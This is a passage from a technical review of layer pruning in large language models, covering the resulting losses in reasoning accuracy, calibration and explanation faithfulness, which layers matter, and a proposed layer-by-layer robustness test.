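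The figures are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. Wang and colleagues apparently ran the same settings again as baselines for two other experiments. At 4,096 tokens with one layer removed, those runs scored 44.4% and 43.3%, compared with 37.4% in the table. The gap between removing one layer and removing two is much larger than the variation between these runs.

Letting the model try each problem several times did not close the gap either. Wang and colleagues measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct, for up to 32 samples. If a pruned model had a 15% chance on every problem and each attempt were independent, 32 attempts would solve

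1 − 0.85^32 = 99%

of them. With two or more layers removed, the model stayed well below the dense one however many samples it drew. It must have had almost no chance on some of the problems that the dense model could solve, which random slips would not explain.

Many of the failed solutions repeat themselves. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if any 30-token sequence appeared at least ten times. For Qwen3-8B, the share of looping answers rose from 10% to 40% after one deletion by Block Influence, and to 100% after two. Fine-tuning reduced the share to 3% or less but did not restore the dense model's accuracy, so the loops are probably more a symptom than the cause. Shrestha and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by removing single layers. Some deletions sharply lowered maths and coding scores while the text stayed fluent, and one made Mistral ramble after a valid answer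 without lowering its score.

Fine-tuning also restored the model's self-checking. An automated judge counted how often s1.1-7B checked its own results on AIME24. The average fell from 2.2 checks per problem to 0.9 after the deletion of one layer chosen by Block Influence, then rose to 2.3 after fine-tuning. A user who judged the repaired model by how often it checked its results would overestimate it.

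Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 worked solutions does not restore the benefit of longer reasoning. Their LoRA results on Qwen3-8B suggest that much depends on which layers are removed. The best tuned version scored 56.7% on AIME24 after removal of the two layers just before the last, but only 20.0% after removal of two layers chosen by Block Influence. Both scores are probably too high, because the researchers picked the best of five learning rates on the same 30 problems. The 56.7% score fell to 26.7% at the next lower learning rate.

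### Confidence and explanations

Even on label-scored tests, accuracy doesn't measure how confident a model is or which words its answer depends on. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) measured both for five models on eight such tests. They removed up to 16 attention sublayers and kept every feed-forward sublayer, so their results may not apply to removing whole layers, which usually does more damage.

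A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error sorts the answers into bins by confidence (ten in this study) and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total number of answers. If a model is right on 70 of 100 answers it gave with 90% confidence, that bin has a mismatch of 0.20.

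Removing more attention sublayers generally increased calibration error for Mistral-7B and the Llama models, and calibration error sometimes changed much more than accuracy did. The Qwen3 models became better calibrated on the three sentiment tests. This is not necessarily an improvement, because a model that guesses between two equally common labels with 50% confidence is useless but has a calibration error of about zero. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that pruning brought the Qwen3 models' confidence and accuracy closer together by lowering both.

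To study explanations, they used LIME and Kernel SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to an answer by changing the input and watching the output. An explanation is faithful if the words it picks out really do drive the answer. One measure of this is comprehensiveness, the fall in the model's confidence when the highest-ranked words are deleted:

comprehensiveness = average of [confidence on the full text − confidence without the top-ranked words]

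The average covers several cut-offs, from the top 10% of tokens to the top 50%. If removing the supposedly important words lowers confidence from 90% to 60%, the difference is 0.30. A value near zero means the model's confidence hardly depended on those words.

The table shows accuracy and LIME comprehensiveness on BoolQ, the yes-or-no test.

| Attention sublayers removed | Llama-2-7B: accuracy | Llama-2-7B: comprehensiveness | Llama-3-8B: accuracy | Llama-3-8B: comprehensiveness |
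|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 0.28 | 82.1% | 0.38 |
| 1 | 77.7% | 0.27 | 82.0% | 0.09 |
| 4 | 77.9% | 0.29 | 82.2% | 0.34 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 0.11 | 82.3% | 0.34 |
| 12 | 74.7% | 0.08 | 80.0% | 0.33 |
| 16 | 64.6% | 0.00 | 80.7% | 0.37 |

With eight sublayers removed, Llama-2 was nearly as accurate as before, but deleting the words that LIME ranked highest had less than half as much effect on its confidence. The Llama-3 figures are harder to believe. This effect, known as comprehensiveness, collapsed when one sublayer was removed but recovered when four were, and four other tests show a weaker version of the same pattern. If removing the first sublayer had really changed how the model processes a passage, removing three more would be unlikely to undo the change, so something may have gone wrong in that run.

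Lower comprehensiveness may also have a simpler cause, which is that the model starts out less confident. A two-label model that starts at 60% confidence can drop only ten points before it reaches an even split, while one that starts at 90% can drop forty. Tropeano and colleagues acknowledge that falling confidence may account for part of the change. Dividing each drop by the starting confidence would partly test this explanation.

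### Consequences for robustness tests

These four studies show that label accuracy is an incomplete measure of what pruning does. None of them used inputs altered to mislead the model, so they leave open whether the hidden damage is worse on adversarial inputs. The closest to an adversarial comparison is between the two ARC tests in the study by Tropeano and colleagues. With 16 attention sublayers removed, Mistral-7B kept 61% of its margin over guessing on ARC-Easy and 48% on ARC-Challenge. The equal-odds calculation predicts 38% on ARC-Challenge, so the model did no worse there than a general loss of ability would imply.

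Lower confidence could still make a pruned model much easier to attack. Suppose a dense model gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 95%, and its pruned version gives it 70%. Both are right on the original text. A synonym that lowers this probability by 25 points leaves the dense model at 70% but takes the pruned one to 45%, which flips its answer. If pruning generally shrinks the margin between the correct label and the other one, TextFooler should need fewer word changes to defeat a layer-pruned model, even if its accuracy is unchanged. Researchers could check this by recording the margin on every item before and after pruning and then running the attack.

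The obvious way to test the robustness of written reasoning is to give a layer-pruned model both GSM8K and its altered version, GSM-Plus. The pruned Llama that reached 60% on GSM8K after recovery training would still solve enough problems for a drop on GSM-Plus to be visible. All the comparisons above used different questions for the two answer formats, so scoring the same problems again with answer options would also separate the effect of the format from that of the questions.

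## Which layers robustness depends on

Pruned models of the same size can differ greatly depending on which layers were removed. If some layers mattered mainly for adversarial or unfamiliar inputs, a pruning method could protect robustness by keeping them, with little downside. Researchers have learned a good deal about which layers a model can lose, but nearly all their experiments measure perplexity or ordinary accuracy.

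### The layers each method removes

Ding and colleagues list the layers that four methods removed from LLaMA-2-7B. The table shows which 12 of the 32 layers each method removed. The layers appear to be numbered from 0, nearest the input, to 31.

| Method | Layers removed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT | 19–30 | 158 |
| Shortened LLaMA | 18–29 | 305 |
| SLEB | 7, 8, 12–15, 21–25, 29 | 58 |
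| Shapley method | 8–12, 14, 18, 21, 23–25, 27 | 38 |

ShortGPT and Shortened LLaMA each removed one block of consecutive late layers, while SLEB and the Shapley method removed scattered middle and late layers. No method removed layers 0 to 6 or the final layer from this model, Vicuna-7B, LLaMA-3-8B or LLaMA-2-13B. This pattern doesn't hold for every model and task. SLEB removed layers 6, 7 and 3 first from OPT-6.7B, and TALE removed only layer 3 from Llama-3.1-8B to improve its GSM8K score.

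The two late runs differ by a single layer. ShortGPT kept layer 18 and removed layer 30, while Shortened LLaMA did the reverse. Keeping layer 18 instead of layer 30 roughly halved perplexity and raised accuracy from 36.1% to 41.6% on ARC-Easy and from 60.8% to 68.9% on WSC273. Scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the two adversarially filtered tests, changed by less than a point. Layer 18 was more useful than layer 30 on the unfiltered tests, with no sign of an extra benefit on the filtered ones. Both models were close to guessing on ARC-Challenge, but their HellaSwag scores of about 44% were far enough above chance to reveal a difference.

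The set of layers that the Shapley method removes from LLaMA-2-7B is fairly stable. Ding and colleagues ran the method with nine combinations of calibration text, sample size and number of masks, and eight of the 12 removed layers were the same every time (10, 11, 12, 14, 21, 23, 24 and 25). But differences in the other four were enough to make perplexity on the Penn Treebank vary more than twofold. The method also removes different layers from different models. The first three layers removed were 21, 23 and 11 from LLaMA-2-7B, but 26, 24 and 29 from Vicuna-7B, which has the same dimensions.

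The choice of layers had a much larger effect on LLaMA-3-8B. The next table shows the results after nine deletions, without recovery training.

| Method | Layers removed | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley method | 8–12, 19, 24–26 | 45 | 59.3% | 32.4% | 55.6% |
| SLEB | 7, 13, 14, 18, 22, 23, 25, 26, 28 | 64 | 53.6% | 32.7% | 52.2% |
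| ShortGPT | 21–29 | 2,550 | 39.9% | 31.8% | 31.6% |
| Shortened LLaMA | 20, 22–29 | 5,928 | 37.5% | 30.4% | 29.1% |

Perplexity was about 130 times as high with Shortened LLaMA as with the Shapley method, but the two models' ARC-Challenge scores were two points apart, which is within sampling error. Testing only on ARC-Challenge would therefore have missed how much the choice of layers mattered.

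Both ShortGPT and Shortened LLaMA removed layers 18 to 29 when 12 layers were cut. Perplexity rose to about 15,100, but HellaSwag accuracy also rose, to 37.7%, nearly nine points above Shortened LLaMA's score with nine layers removed. That difference is far too large to be sampling error on about 10,000 questions. The three additional layers removed, 18, 19 and 21, were therefore together lowering HellaSwag accuracy in the damaged model, though they might not do so in the intact model.

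### Similarity scores and actual damage

Under ShortGPT's cosine score, a layer counts as unimportant if it barely changes the direction of the residual stream. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* that, for any dataset of distinct inputs, there is a transformer that answers every item correctly but gets every item wrong once its lowest-scoring layer is removed. That layer's score can be arbitrarily close to zero.

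The construction works because later layers can amplify a small change. Suppose a layer changes one number in a long vector from −0.01 to 0.01, and a later layer multiplies that number by 1,000 to choose between two labels. The first layer barely changes the vector's direction, but deleting that layer changes the answer.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens in trained models, so Hinostroza and colleagues also removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and tested them on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter. The correlation between the cosine score and the change in performance was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo, where a perfect predictor would give −1. In OLMo, layer 16 had a very low cosine score, but removing it lowered the model's accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and accuracy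 on ARC-Challenge fell to chance.

They also report that cosine similarity gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. This figure is not very informative, because a random ordering of 28 layers would give the wrong rank in 96.4% of cases. The share of large errors, 53.6%, is more informative, though it depends on the threshold they chose for a large error.

Their alternative, relevance, measures how much accuracy on the task itself falls when a layer is removed. It equals one minus the share of above-chance accuracy that the model retains, with scores below chance counted as zero retention. Relevance varied widely between tasks. When layer 14 was removed from OLMo, the loss was about 41% on MathInstruct, a set of maths problems, and about 1% on Code Alpaca.

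Hinostroza and colleagues then used the measure to remove a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B. The full model averaged 70.0% across eight tests. When they chose what to remove separately for each test, using its training questions, the pruned models averaged 67.5%, compared with 59.5% for cosine similarity. Choosing once, using a mixture of all eight training sets, gave 65.0%. Choosing with C4 web text gave only 50.2%, worse than cosine similarity.

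One of these results bears on robustness. Choosing what to remove using ARC-Easy questions gave a score of 51.4% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 49.6% when using ARC-Challenge's own training questions. The difference is within sampling error, and ARC-Easy has about twice as many questions, which may make the selection less noisy. But if ARC-Challenge's filtered questions depended on particular layers that the easier questions didn't need, using ARC-Challenge to choose should have given the better score.

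### Deep layers and reasoning

Gromov and colleagues found that neighbouring deep layers had the most similar representations, except for the final layer, which they advise never removing. MMLU accuracy dropped sharply after they removed about half the layers from Llama-2 models, 35% from Mistral-7B, 25% from Phi-2 and 20% from the Qwen models.

A simpler rule is to delete the deepest layers except the final one. Without recovery training, this damaged Llama-2-70B badly even at small pruning fractions. After training, the model did about as well as one pruned by similarity. The deep layers in that experiment therefore contributed to the model's performance, but recovery training easily made up for their removal.

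The same model's GSM8K and HellaSwag scores fell as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. Its MMLU score stayed flat even when it wrote out its reasoning before answering, so they suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge or writing long answers. But this version of MMLU is a weak control, because the full model scored only about 43% on it, versus 69% on the usual version.

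Much of the early drop on HellaSwag under similarity-based pruning came from removing the wrong layers for this test. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaMA-3-8B but chose the layers by accuracy on HellaSwag's training questions. The pruned model still scored over 75% with 22% of its layers removed, compared with 78.9% for the full model. HellaSwag is adversarially filtered and MMLU is not, but the contrast between them is therefore weak evidence that deep layers protect a model from tempting wrong answers.

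The scoring method also affects which layers seem to matter. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they scored MMLU by the probabilities of the answers, only the earliest layers seemed to matter much. When the models had to write out their answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops. A robustness test scored by answer probabilities could therefore miss a layer that the model needs for written answers.

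One study concludes that reasoning relies heavily on deeper layers, but its results are more mixed. On GSM8K, removing single layers hurt Qwen3-8B most at layers that included 6, 23 and 35, and the worst drops exceeded 50 points. Layer 35 is the final layer, which pruning methods normally keep. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the largest drops on GSM8K came from removing shallow and middle layers.

Removing an early layer from LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered its HellaSwag score by up to 30 points, while removing any single middle or late layer made almost no difference. This seems to conflict with the immediate drop that Gromov and colleagues saw. They tested a different model, but the results probably also differ because they removed groups of layers, and each deep layer may be dispensable only while its neighbours remain.

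### Nearby layers and later repair

Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) measured such interactions directly in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*. They divided the layers of four models into groups of two and tested removing every combination of up to six groups, or up to four in the largest model. This gave about 53,000 pruned models. They scored each one by its loss on short passages from WikiText-2, first without repair and then with a linear map fitted in place of each removed run of layers.

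If c(i) is the increase in loss from removing group i, the interaction between groups i and j is

μ(i, j) = c(i and j together) − c(i) − c(j)

A positive interaction means that removing both members of a pair does more harm than their separate losses would suggest. Most pairs had a positive interaction, which was strongest between neighbours and close to zero beyond about ten layers. The exceptions were a few critical groups, usually the first ones, whose removal alone more than doubled perplexity and which the best combination always kept.

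Because of these interactions, removing one long block without repair is usually a bad choice. When 12 layers were removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the best single block gave nearly three times the perplexity of the best scattered set. The Shapley results on LLaMA-2-7B fit this pattern. Of the nine runs, only the two with the highest Penn Treebank perplexity removed layers 10 to 14 and 21 to 25 as solid blocks.

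Repairing the model changed which set of layers was best to remove. One linear map can replace the joint effect of a whole block of layers, so the best set became a single block, or a block plus one other run of layers. With 12 layers removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the best set for a repaired model gave a perplexity of 35.1. When Su and colleagues removed the best set for an unrepaired model and then repaired the model, perplexity was 44.1.

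Further training can make it matter less which layers are removed. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of LLaMA-3-8B's layers and then trained the model with LoRA, choosing layers at random worked about as well as choosing them carefully. But with half the layers removed, choosing by accuracy kept 42% of the model's chance-corrected performance, compared with 31% for cosine similarity and 21% for random removal. They stopped training when the test score was best, so all these figures are probably a little high.

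A layer whose removal does little harm before repair may therefore be a poor choice if repair follows. For the same reason, running an adversarial test before repair could lead to the wrong choice of layers.

### Layers behind particular tests

Su and colleagues also report task scores, which are the best evidence so far that particular layers matter for some filtered tests. The table compares three ways of removing eight of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all with the same linear repair. The first removes a deep block. The second removes middle layers, chosen by a greedy search that minimizes perplexity on WikiText-2 after repair. The third uses the same search but guides it with training questions from five tasks. The last five columns show chance-corrected retention.

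| Layers chosen by | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShortGPT (deep block) | 39.4 | 63% | 50% | 68% | 91% | 97% |
| Search on WikiText-2 | 22.6 | 64% | 21% | 71% | 19% | 5% |
| Search on task questions | 34.6 | 79% | 53% | 68% | 76% | 54% |

The first two models did about equally well on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, but the one that lost middle layers did far worse on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande. General difficulty does not explain this difference. The equal-odds calculation predicts that both models would retain about 44% on ARC-Challenge, but the one that lost middle layers retained only 21%, more than four standard errors lower.

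However, filtering doesn't explain which scores fell. The score on HellaSwag, which is filtered, hardly changed, while the score on MMLU, which is unfiltered, fell almost to guessing. The model still gave at least 80% of its probability to the four option letters, so the MMLU loss doesn't come from a failure to follow the answer format. The removed middle layers seem to support some ability that ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande and MMLU all require, but that ability is unlikely to be resistance to tricky wrong answers.

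The position of these layers depends on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the eight layers selected by ShortGPT reduced the MMLU score to 24.1%, about the level of guessing, while removing layers selected by a search guided by MMLU questions left it at 53.0%.

In another experiment, Su and colleagues guided the search with only ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. With eight layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 54.3% on ARC-Challenge and WinoGrande, the same as when the search also used training questions from those two tests. Across four models and two pruning levels, adding those questions changed the average by between −1.3 and +2.2 points. HellaSwag is also filtered, so the experiment does not cleanly compare ordinary and adversarial tests. But the result agrees with the ARC result from Hinostroza and colleagues. In both cases, the search found the layers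 needed for a filtered test without using questions from that test.

### Damage and specific roles

If removing a layer lowers a model's ANLI score, the layer may be needed for nearly every task rather than for robustness in particular. For example, removing layer 16 from OLMo reduced its ARC-Challenge score to chance, but also severely lowered its average performance across all ten datasets, so the result is no evidence that the layer has a special role in answering filtered questions.

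Deleting layers one at a time can also underestimate their importance. If two layers do the same job, removing either one may barely change the result of an adversarial test, because the other remains.

Removing layers may lower accuracy both because their computation is lost and because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. Su and colleagues tried to separate these causes by replacing removed layers with their average update, which keeps the residual stream closer to its usual values. The interactions between neighbouring layers remained, so at least those interactions seem to come from lost computation. Su and colleagues measured this only with loss on ordinary text.

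A layer's role can also change with the input. In the TALE experiments, deleting some layers lowered the error on shifted inputs and raised it on familiar ones. So a layer that seems to protect a model from one kind of adversarial item could be useless or harmful on another.

### A layer-by-layer test

To show that a layer matters specifically for robustness, researchers would have to compare its effect on an adversarial test with its effect on an ordinary counterpart. For layer i, the simplest measure is

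S(i) = (drop on the adversarial test without i) − (drop on the ordinary test without i)

Both drops are in percentage points from the full model's score. A positive value means removing the layer lowered the score more on the adversarial test than on the other test. G(i), the robustness gap for a model without layer i, is a better measure because it corrects both test scores for chance.

The next table compares the two measures in an invented example. Both tests have three labels, and the full model scores 85% on the ordinary test and 65% on the adversarial one.

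| Layer removed | Ordinary score | Adversarial score | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 62% | −2 points | 0 points |
| B | 84% | 55% | +9 points | +30 points |
| C | 34% | 34% | −20 points | −1 point |

Only layer B matters mainly for the adversarial test. Layer A contributes equally to the adversarial and ordinary tests, and the model fails without layer C. The difference between the tests for C is close to zero after the correction, so the raw difference of −20 points doesn't show that C matters mainly for the ordinary test.

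ANLI and MNLI would be a suitable pair for a model that scores well above chance on both. To allow for ANLI's greater difficulty, the researchers could compare only items on which the full model was equally confident. They should also keep below-chance scores as they are instead of counting them as zero, as the relevance measure does.

The experiment would need many test items because it makes 32 comparisons on a 32-layer model. Suppose each test has 3,200 items, and removing a layer changes whether the model answers correctly on 10% of them. Each drop in accuracy then has a standard error of √(0.10 / 3,200), or 0.56 points, and the difference between the two drops has a standard error of 0.79 points. After a correction for 32 comparisons, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an S of about 3.2 points. It could detect the effect of layer B in the invented example, but it would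 miss small effects.

Removing layers in pairs would show whether one layer can compensate for the loss of another. Following Su and colleagues, the interaction between layers i and j is G(i, j) − G(i) − G(j). A 32-layer model has 496 pairs, but if interactions on adversarial tests also fade between layers more than ten apart, testing 265 would be enough. Label scoring is fast, so computing time should not be a serious obstacle, but the researchers would need to confirm the strongest interactions on new items.

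The researchers should then repeat the measurement on several models, both with and without repair. Layer numbers do not carry over between models, so they would need to check whether each model has layers with a large gap and whether those layers lie at similar relative depths. If a linear repair removed a layer's gap, a simple approximation of that layer would be enough to preserve robustness, and there would be less reason to keep the layer when pruning.

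A first version of this test could use existing data. Hinostroza and colleagues removed each layer in turn from Mistral, Pythia and OLMo and tested the models on both ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. They present the single-layer results mainly as heat maps, so calculating G for every layer would require the underlying scores. ARC-Challenge is only weakly adversarial, so layers with a large gap there would be candidates for further tests with ANLI and TextFooler.
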